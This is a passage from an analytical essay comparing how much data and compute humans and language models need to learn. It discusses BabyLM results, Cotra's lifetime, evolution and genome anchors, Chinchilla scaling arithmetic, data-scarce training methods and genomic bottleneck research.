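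Experiments confirm that acting on the world helps learning. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their paws by sight and to avoid a steep drop, while the carried ones did not, although they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. Human infants are also selective about what they explore. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed to pass through a solid wall. The infants then preferred that car to a new toy, and many of them banged it on the table, as if to check that it was solid.

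Branwen still doubts that choice explains much, because children choose so badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Branwen spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game because he enjoyed the sound. He points out that an adult would explore a new game or computer far more systematically. The choices in his examples are much less efficient than halving the range with every question, though they don't prove that children learn nothing from repetition.

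Repetition also happens inside the brain. When a rat sleeps after running along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same order as on the track, only faster. A brain can therefore use one experience many times. Engineers similarly pass the same text through a model repeatedly. In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, the organisers at first allowed any number of passes, on the grounds that people return to their memories. Since 2025 they have allowed at most ten. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that the organisers offered no justification for allowing unlimited passes and that an infant hears each sentence only once. The objection seems too strong, given the evidence of replay in rats, but nobody has shown that children replay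 millions of sentences.

People also produce new material by thinking. Someone who talked silently to themselves at 160 words a minute, for every waking minute until age 18, would produce about a billion words. That is five times what Patel's average person hears and reads, but still far less than 10 trillion.

The number of words may be the wrong measure, though. A mathematician who works through a proof learns what follows from things she already knew, which takes effort but no new data from outside. Machines can benefit in the same way. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a method of making data, in which a company uses computing power to find answers that pass a check and then trains the model on them. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that recombining a small set of texts in new ways can partly make up for the set's small size. A learner that makes much of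 its own data needs less from outside, but it needs more computation to produce that data.

### Models trained on a child's share of data

BabyLM has had two main tracks since it began in 2023. One limits a model's training data to 10 million words, about what a child hears in its first few years, and the other to 100 million, which is closer to the whole of childhood. The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

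The best models in Bazin and colleagues' review chose correctly on English grammar tests 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%. So models learn most of English grammar from as much text as a child might encounter, and most of that from the first 10 million words.

Child-scale models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that these models barely beat guessing on tests of question formation, and that training on more text doesn't help, at least up to the largest amount they tested. Children reach adult-like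 grammar by about age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the contest, are more positive. They conclude that a language model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, although not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns. The two groups mostly disagree about which tests matter.

Researchers have also tried giving the models more of what makes childhood different:

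- **Simple sentences first.** Sorting the text by difficulty has brought no consistent gain.
- **Speech to children.** In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on Wikipedia.
- **Pictures.** In 2024 no entry that learned from images and text beat the organisers' own examples, and the single entry in 2025 did not either.
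- **A teacher.** In 2025 some models could practise with feedback from a larger one. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, judge this less effective so far than plain training on text.

These experiments only weakly imitate a childhood. A captioned photograph conveys much less than a child's surroundings do, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image features they supplied may have held the models back. Still, the results don't support the view that simply adding pictures or conversation to present methods would close the gap. The gains have come mainly from changes to the networks and to what they learn to predict. Even these gains have slowed in the 100-million-word track, where no entry in 2025 beat the average score of the previous year's winner. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026)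 announced a fourth round with the same two limits and a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published a model trained on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one boy's head between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The model learned to match frames with the words people were speaking at the time, about a quarter of a million words in all. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67%.

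So a model without any special machinery for language can learn what some common nouns refer to from a child's own view. But its score fell to 35% on clean pictures of objects that looked unlike the ones in the boy's home. The model also learned from written transcripts, so it did not have to find words in a stream of sound. The tests covered names for visible things, not verbs or sentences.

Branwen points out that artificial networks often learn roughly as fast as animals from the same data. In one experiment he cites, researchers raised newly hatched chicks in boxes where screens showed a single object, then trained networks on simulated views from inside the boxes. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. For this sort of vision, networks may need no more data than animals do.

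The gap between people and models trained on little text is clearest in flexible thinking. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by giving them new tasks in a prompt, but found that the models could not reliably learn that way. They cite research in which the internal circuits for this skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 9 to 18 times as many as Patel estimates the average person encounters by age 18. The models also did little better than guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world, and those trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker says too little or strays from the point. By contrast, a five-year-old in a quiet home, who has heard about 6 million words by Frank's lower estimate, can learn the rules of a new board game.

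## Whether learning from little data also takes little compute

People learn from far fewer words than language models do, but perhaps only because the brain does much more computation on each one. On the estimates below, it performs more than 3,000 times as many operations for each token a person hears or reads as OpenAI used on each token of GPT-3's training text. This ratio overstates how much computation the brain uses to learn from each token, because much of its computation goes to seeing, moving and other activities. Even with those included, the brain's total computation over an upbringing is small by the standards of today's AI companies.

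### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known version of this estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), for Open Philanthropy. She assumes that a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, and that a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 1e24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor.

A thousand data-centre GPUs at full speed would do that much work in about 12 days. Large training runs usually get about 40% of their chips' advertised speed, so it would take about a month in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5e26 to train Grok 4. That is about 20 lifetimes' worth of computing for GPT-4 and 500 for Grok 4.

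The anchor inherits all the uncertainty in the brain's speed. The last row of the table applies a correction that Cotra thought necessary.

| Assumption | Total FLOP | 1,000 GPUs at full speed | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain does 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e23 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Brain does 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 | 12 days | 29 days |
| Brain does 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1e15 FLOP/s, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 1e27 | 32 years | 79 years |

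A modest cluster could easily supply the compute in the first two rows, and could supply the compute in the third given enough time. Whether training takes little compute therefore depends mostly on whether the factor of 1,000 should be included.

### The factor of a thousand

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, which she defines as AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She gave several reasons to expect that training it would take much more than one human lifetime's worth of compute.

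Existing models already needed more experience than a person gets. A person would take about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra also expected a transformative model to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. Bigger models generally need more data too, so a model that takes ten times the compute to run takes roughly a hundred times the compute to train.

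Another reason was Christiano's finding that manufactured objects typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought that raising a brain was more like making one than running one. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which programmers would have to find by trial and error or make the model learn. Cotra settled on a median factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", with a very wide range around it.

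In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes objects to the comparison with manufacturing. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how many operations a chip would need to match a brain, so it already includes the inefficiency of chips. Suppose an engineer calculates that a simulated brain would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a real brain draws. It would make no sense to raise this to 200 megawatts just because machines are usually 1,000 times less efficient than organisms.

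He thinks the right factor is well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to improve their code. Some neural circuits, for example, do little more than produce a steady rhythm. Simulating one might mean tracking 30 cells and all their connections, but a single line of code that computes a sine wave would do the same job.

Byrnes is right about the double counting, but this removes only one of Cotra's reasons. Her point about data remains, and he answers it by assuming that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's networks, that people can understand it, and that they will eventually work it out. A copy of that algorithm would presumably need about as much experience as a person does. One commenter replied that most of the argument depends on these assumptions, and Byrnes agreed that the essay only covers what follows if they are true.

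Cotra herself gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP in 2019, and several companies could have afforded far more, so she thought somebody would already have built transformative AI if a few lifetimes of computing were enough. That evidence has become stronger since. Training Grok 4 took half of her corrected figure of 1e27 FLOP, and the model still couldn't do everything a human expert can. These results count against training with little compute by present methods, but hardly at all against Byrnes's version, which relies on an algorithm that nobody has found.

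### Fitting thirty years into a month

A cluster with enough FLOP may still not finish in 12 days. A child learns things in order, and a thousand GPUs help only if the builder can divide up the work. Either a single simulated learner has to run about 1,000 times faster than a person, or many copies have to learn at once and pool the results.

Byrnes thinks a single learner could run much faster than real time. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times as large on the same hardware would take 140 days. If that run covered 30 years of experience, the learner would get about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. The brain has many slow parts working at the same time, so he expects its algorithm to divide well among chips. He imagines 400 chips, each simulating a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide. Most nerve connections are shorter than that, so most signals would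 stay inside one chip. He estimates that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the total, though he says he is no expert on dividing programs among chips.

Memory bandwidth could be a tighter limit. Cannell estimates that the program must read 1e14 bytes a second from memory to run at human speed. A thousand GPUs that each read 1e12 bytes a second could run it at ten times human speed, so 30 years of learning would still take three years. Copies that learn in parallel avoid this problem because they can share each read from memory.

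Byrnes imagines making ten copies of a program with the mind of an eight-year-old. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asks whether a programmer could then combine everything the copies learned into one mind, as if it had done all ten things in turn.

Engineers routinely do something like this with today's networks. Each GPU works out how its own batch of text should change the parameters, and the program averages the changes and applies them to every copy. Byrnes imagines a biologist answering that brains never evolved to merge. A commenter replied that animals can't split and rejoin, so they provide no evidence about whether their learning algorithm would allow merging. More examples should also give any learner a better estimate of what to change.

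The commenter's best example also shows that merging many small training steps into fewer large ones can save time but increase the total computing. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image network with 3,000 large steps instead of the usual 117,000 small ones, which cut the number of steps that have to happen in order by a factor of 39. But each large step used all 50,000 training images, so the total computing rose about tenfold.

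Byrnes is cautiously optimistic, though he can't say whether merging would reduce the 30 years to 15 or to two. Some subjects have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponents. He also thinks 30 years is more than necessary, because the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults.

### Twenty against several hundred million

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Training the system would therefore take several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. Byrnes puts that ratio at about 20 for a human engineer.

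Most of the gap comes from a difference in the amount of experience. A brain does about the same amount of computing each year whether the person is at school or at work, so the ratio for a person is the number of years spent growing up. For a language model, training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading it afterwards, so the ratio is about three times the number of years it would take to read the training text. The table assumes a reading speed of three tokens a second, day and night.

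| Learner | Years of experience | Training compute ÷ one year's running |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 3,200 | 9,500 |
| Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 106,000 | 320,000 |
| Model trained on 200 trillion tokens | 2.1 million | 6.3 million |
| Karnofsky's human-level system | – | several hundred million |

Karnofsky's number is larger than those for existing models because it is for a much bigger model. He took it from Cotra's report, which also estimates training compute by extrapolating from present networks instead of from a human life. She assumes a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, has about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and needs more data as the number of parameters grows.

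Her median then lies between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, depending on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts words, but might take months when it learns to run a company. Dividing these values by the compute used in a year of running at 1e16 FLOP/s gives ratios from about 30 million to 300 trillion, so Karnofsky's figure is near the low end of a very uncertain range.

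A company with many customers can tolerate a high ratio of training compute to running compute. As *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out, a model needs to learn a skill only once, and the company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Someone with a modest cluster and no customers can't do this. If the ratio were 20, any machine able to run the program could also train it, given 20 years or a way to merge copies. If the ratio were several hundred million, that person couldn't train the program even if the finished version ran on a gaming card.

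### What a bigger model can save

If bigger models learn more from each word, a builder might be able to make up for a lack of data with size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula that most people use to test this. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with it:

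error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The next term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the last is the error due to limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

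The saving from extra size follows in a few steps:

1. For a fixed amount of compute, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less data. The best balance is where the two effects on the error cancel, which happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. If the data term is 1 unit, the size term is 0.82, and they add up to 1.82.
2. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^0.28, or 1.21. To keep the total at 1.82, the size term has to fall from 0.82 to 0.61.
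3. That takes a model 2.4 times as large. It trains on half as many tokens, so the compute rises by a factor of 2.4 ÷ 2, or 1.2.
4. However large the model, its size term can't fall below zero. The data term can therefore grow to 1.82 units at most, which happens when the data shrinks by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or 8.5.

E, A and B cancel out, so the result depends only on the two exponents. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the original data from a chart in the paper, concluded that the published fit was poor, and estimated new exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. The table shows how much compute it takes to reach the same error with less data for each pair of exponents.

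| Data used | Compute, 2022 constants | Compute, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| A quarter | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |
| A fifth | 6.3 times | 12 times |
| A seventh | 72 times | 35,000 times |
| An eighth | 1,500 times | impossible |
| Smallest possible share | 1/8.5 | 1/7.1 |

Patel makes the same argument but puts the limit on data savings at about tenfold, and the refit lowers it slightly. Saving a modest amount of data takes little extra compute, but the amount needed for larger savings soon becomes absurd. Even the smallest data gap between people and models in the earlier comparison was 14,000-fold, far beyond that limit.

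The limit depends on the starting point. Companies often train small models on far more text than the balanced amount, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has had 100 times as much text per parameter as is best for its compute, a model of unlimited size could match it with about a two-hundredth of the data, under the 2022 constants. Part of the gap between people and deployed models may therefore come from companies' choice to save on running costs, but a factor of 200 is still far smaller than 14,000.

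Present methods make poor use of extra parameters, as a brain-sized example shows. Suppose a network has 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, and is trained once on the 280 million tokens that Patel's average person encounters by 18. This would take about 1.7e23 FLOP, within the range of estimates for a human lifetime. According to the formula, the network would predict text no better than a model with 90 million parameters trained on 2.4 billion tokens. That model would be smaller than the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 and would take about a hundred-thousandth as much compute to train.

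So people can't just be very large Chinchilla-style learners. The formula describes one family of networks, trained with one method and mostly on text used only once, so it doesn't show how little data another kind of learner would need. The brain-sized example also extends it to models thousands of times larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues trained. And the formula measures average error in predicting text, which is only loosely connected to whether a model can do a scientist's work.

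### Why people might need so little

Carl Shulman, who has advised Open Philanthropy on AI, starts from the limited human lifespan. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that by Chinchilla's standards a brain of human size should get "many millions of years of education". The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so a brain with 100 trillion parameters would need 2e15 tokens, which would take about 20 million years at three tokens a second.

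An animal that spends much longer learning will probably die before it can use what it learned. Shulman imagines a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months. If it spends 30 months learning instead of three, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving to use what it learned. A company that trains a model ten times longer pays only about ten times as much. Evolution should therefore produce brains that are much too large for the amount of experience they get, with a far lower ratio of training compute to running compute than an AI company's models have.

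This explains well why childhood lasts 20 years instead of 20 million, but not why 20 years is enough. The law that makes the brain look undertrained also implies that vastly oversizing a model reduces the data it needs by at most a factor of 8.5. Shulman says that brains are more efficient than current models and that algorithms still have to improve to match them, so he doesn't claim that size accounts for everything.

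Byrnes added other doubts to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* in June 2023. He doesn't think the brain's memory is nearly large enough for Shulman's explanation to be the main one. He also thinks the explanation fits poorly with the way people's skills level off, since a badly undertrained learner should keep improving for as long as it practises, though he notes that ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret.

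A year later, he suggested that the brain might use its spare capacity to keep track of an enormous number of other possible explanations, nearly all of them false, in case one gradually gathers enough evidence to take seriously. On this view, the picture of the world that a person believes and acts on takes up only a small part of the brain's storage. A small network has no room for the unlikely explanations, so it needs more examples before it can find the right one.

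This would explain how 100 trillion synapses could hold only 10 to 100 GB of useful knowledge. It would also explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. After training, they can discard the large model's failed guesses. If Byrnes is right, an expert-level program might run on one card but need far more memory while it learned.

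In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen gives size a different role. He thinks ordinary training stops at the nearest solution that works, which tends to be a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. A simpler rule that also covers unfamiliar cases may lie much further away. He proposes reaching it with a hugely oversized network, a small and varied set of examples, and a high learning rate, which means large changes to the parameters at each step. These changes would keep knocking the network out of memorised solutions, and the extra parameters would give it more routes to a better one.

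Small networks sometimes behave a little like this. In an effect called grokking, a network memorises a set of arithmetic problems and fails on new ones, then much later starts getting them right. Branwen rates his theory "unlikely", but thinks it would also explain why children forget so much, go through odd phases and take years to become competent. He proposes testing it by training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.

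If he is right, training might need little arithmetic but still require expensive hardware. He suggests a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion. The standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a network with 100 trillion would fill about 20,000 GPUs with 80 GB each. He also expects such training to need many steps in sequence, which a big cluster can't speed up much. He thinks it would favour unusual chips that finish each step very quickly.

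The remaining explanation is that brains use a different and better learning rule. Byrnes believes this, and says the brain's algorithm might involve something like writing and testing small programs. Branwen doubts it. Researchers have proposed many rules that neurons could plausibly follow since Donald Hebb published the first in 1949, but Branwen says that at best they do about as well as backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network. He also asks why human brains would be so much better than other primates' brains when they look like larger versions of them.

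His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a rule could do badly on tests with plenty of examples and still learn well from a few. The resemblance between human brains and those of other primates doesn't settle the matter either, since all primates might share the better rule. But the hypothesis is also the hardest to test, because it doesn't specify the rule. It is still the explanation that gives the clearest reason to expect training to take little compute, since the right rule might need neither a lot of data nor a large network.

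### Training with scarce text and plenty of compute

AI companies are running short of new text faster than they are running short of chips, so researchers have begun to measure how far extra compute can replace data. The simplest method is to train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, but further repeats soon add little.

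Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford got more out of repetition in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They limited the training data to 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a childhood, but set no limit on compute. Larger models and more repeats eventually made the results worse because the models memorised the text. The researchers fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best value was 30 times the usual one.

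They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that all these changes together would let a learner match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. That figure is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. When they trained one small model to imitate a group of models, it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the group's size. This gives some support to Byrnes's idea that a learner needs spare capacity mainly while it is learning.

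Other researchers changed what the models learn to predict. Most language models predict the next word from the words before it. A diffusion language model fills in words that have been hidden at random, so it has different words to predict each time it goes through a text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that such models can train on the same text about 100 times before the repeats lose much of their value. Diffusion models beat ordinary models when data is scarce, but only after much more computing.

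Jinjie Ni and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens, repeated hundreds of times. It scored 56% on a test of common-sense continuations and 33% on a broad set of exam questions. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The model had learned a good deal about everyday situations but very little expert knowledge.

The largest gain comes from NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that a group called Q Labs started in early 2026. Entrants train on 100 million tokens and may use as much compute as they like. Within weeks, Q Labs reported that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the normal model size for 100 million tokens is 5 million parameters, so the entry was about 3,600 times as large. Q Labs measured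 the saving itself, and it tested text prediction rather than reasoning.

Researchers achieved these five- to tenfold savings in data after only a short period of work. Even if a tenfold saving carried over to frontier models, the smallest gap between people and machines would still be about 1,400-fold. Nearly all of the savings come from more computing, through larger models, more copies or more passes over the same text. With the methods researchers have tested so far, training a model on only as much text as a child encounters would take more computing than reaching the same level of skill by training on the whole internet.

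## What evolution and culture supply

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and an expert learns from teachers and books that pass on the work of millions of people. Counting only one lifetime of experience may therefore leave out most of the training. If so, this is the strongest objection to the premise that experts learn from a modest amount of data. It casts doubt on the claim that training could take little compute, but not on the claim that a finished program could run on little compute.

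### The cost of evolution's search

Besides the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated an evolution anchor, the total computing done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She multiplied three rough guesses:

1. Animals with neurons have existed for about 1e16 seconds, or several hundred million years.
2. On average, about 1e21 of them were alive at any time, nearly all of them tiny creatures like today's nematode worms.
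3. Each performed about 1e4 FLOP/s. The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses.

The product is 1e41 FLOP. Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. All the people alive today together perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 1e25, and for nearly all of that history there were no people. A thousand data-centre GPUs would need about 3 million billion years to do 1e41 FLOP, which is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

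The figure of 1e45 that also appears in this debate comes from a different calculation by the forecaster Ege Erdil. He estimated how much computing the energy the Earth receives from the Sun could power at the thermodynamic limit, then lowered the result by about eleven orders of magnitude, mainly because living things waste most of that energy. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, who collected his and other revisions in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the thermodynamic limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, which brought the figure back close to Cotra's.

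| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All animal brains (Cotra) | 1e41 |
| Solar energy, adjusted down from the thermodynamic limit (Erdil) | 1e45 |
| Solar energy at a human brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6e40 |
| Solar energy at a human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2e40 |
| Every atom in every living thing (the blogger Meandering Moose) | 1e60 |

Another critic, Nuño Sempere, pointed out that a builder would also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved. Running one world in the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5e27 FLOP, barely changing the total, but one world couldn't hold 1e21 worms. Giving each worm its own world would take about 5e48 FLOP, far more than simulating the brains.

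Our own history may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it was, because people can ask the question only on planets where it evolved. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could raise the figure by up to a factor of a million, or not at all if the important abilities appeared only in the last 10 million years.

All these numbers describe what evolution did, and a builder may be able to do much better. Cotra notes that food supply determined the size of animal populations, and that many animals survived or died for reasons unrelated to intelligence. AlphaStar's training used about as much computing as all the worms use in a hundredth of a second. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast and thought there was a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough.

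Evolution also loses nearly everything that animals learn, because an animal's knowledge dies with it and its young inherit little more than its genes. This limits how much evolution can have built into a newborn's brain.

### How much fits in a genome

Human DNA contains about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argued that a genome couldn't hold a trained frontier model, but he gave the genome's size as 3 GB because he counted one byte for each base pair. The correct figure is a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument.

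The genome is also too small to list the connections in a brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a full wiring diagram of the human cortex would take at least 1e15 bits, well over 100,000 times what the genome can hold. Even a mouse brain's wiring diagram would take about 10 TB, according to *Constructive connectomics*. Only very simple animals have genomes large enough to list their brain's connections. The wiring of *C. elegans* takes at most about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

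The true limit for people is probably much lower than 750 MB. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues compared mammal genomes and estimated that natural selection has preserved only about 8% of human DNA, or 60 MB. Much of that builds kidneys, skin and other organs. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander adds that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, so a large genome doesn't mean an organism is intelligent.

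Still, 60 to 750 MB is as much as a language model with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters can store, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. That is roughly the size range of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. If Byrnes is right that an adult knows only about 10 GB, the genome could in theory hold up to 7.5% as much. Patel's argument rules out an inherited frontier model, but a newborn could inherit a useful amount of knowledge about faces, objects or speech.

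Replacing that much knowledge might take very little compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters takes about 3e20 FLOP, or six minutes on a thousand GPUs at full speed. But this assumes a program could learn what evolution supplied as easily as it learns from text, and some of that knowledge may be much harder to find.

### Small but expensive to find

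The genome's size shows how much information evolution passed on, but not how much search it took to find that information. A sixteen-digit safe combination fits on a scrap of paper, but someone without the paper might need 10 million billion guesses. Likewise, the genome could contain a short recipe for an excellent learner that evolution needed an enormous search to discover.

Cotra's genome anchor estimates how much compute such a search would take. She imagines training a model with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s. The model must learn *how* to learn over a lifetime, so she assumes it gets useful feedback only about once every five years of simulated experience. Each five-year trial takes more than 1e24 FLOP, and the model needs roughly a billion trials. Her median estimate is 3e33 FLOP, which would take a thousand GPUs about 100 million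 years.

That is 10 trillion times as much compute as the language model would take, even though the two have similar numbers of parameters. Nearly all the difference comes from how much compute each piece of feedback takes. A language model gets feedback after every word, using about 1e10 FLOP each time.

Cotra doubted the genome anchor and gave it a weight of 10%. Researchers don't know how to make so few parameters control so much computing, and she thought they would already be doing it if it were easy. She also noted that mice have about as much DNA as people. On the same assumptions, training a program to learn new video games within an hour should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it.

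### Animals that are born able

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. None of these animals has had time to learn from large amounts of data.

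Zador calls the gap between small genomes and complicated brains the genomic bottleneck. A genome can't list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain general rules for growing them. He suggests this limit may be useful, because it forces evolution to keep patterns that work in many situations and discard the details. Animals would then be born with structures that help them learn quickly. Young rats, for example, form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, though they still have to learn what is in each place.

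Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested this idea by training an artificial network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to approximate its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's outputs, and repeated the process.

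The small network had about 2,000 parameters, but the large network it built recognised 94% of the digits without further training, compared with 98% after full ordinary training. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training and 10% for guessing.

However, the networks built in this way started with a higher score but did not learn any faster. Networks that had inherited the ability to read digits were slightly slower than blank ones at learning to recognise clothes. One result was encouraging for Zador's idea. Networks that inherited only the first two layers from the photograph task, which detect simple features, got a head start on reading house numbers, and compressed layers helped more than exact copies did.

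So a small genome can give a network a great deal of ability at birth, but these experiments don't explain why people learn new subjects from so few examples. They didn't test this fairly, because the researchers rewarded the genome for performance at birth and not for fast learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) instead evolves a small set of rules for how connections change with experience. If human genes contain something valuable that AI researchers lack, it is more likely to be learning rules like these than abilities present at birth, because evolution could not have prepared people for subjects as recent as algebra.

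### Learning from scratch with inherited goals

Byrnes accepts that animals have many inborn abilities, but he doesn't think the cortex contains them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his wider view that the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem starts almost empty and learns during life. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the goals and rewards that guide the learning. A colt's ability to walk could come from the steering subsystem.

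Some animal experiments support him. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. When the ferrets grew up, they used this hearing area to see. They saw less well with it than with a normal visual area, and its cells were arranged in a less orderly way, so the cortex isn't perfectly uniform. But evolution can't have stored much detailed knowledge about vision in a region meant for hearing.

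Inherited goals could still matter a lot. In an interview with Patel, Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, said that the brain's main secret is its reward functions, not its architecture. A reward function is the score that a learner is trained to improve, called a loss function when lower is better. Language models are mostly trained on a simple one that measures how well they predict the next word. Evolution may have given different parts of the brain many scores of their own, which change as a child grows.

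A preference for faces is an example of how a simple goal could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions evidence that they respond to such patterns even in the womb. The inherited preference could perhaps be little more than an attraction to two dark spots above a third. It would still lead the baby to spend many hours looking at people, and the cortex could learn the rest.

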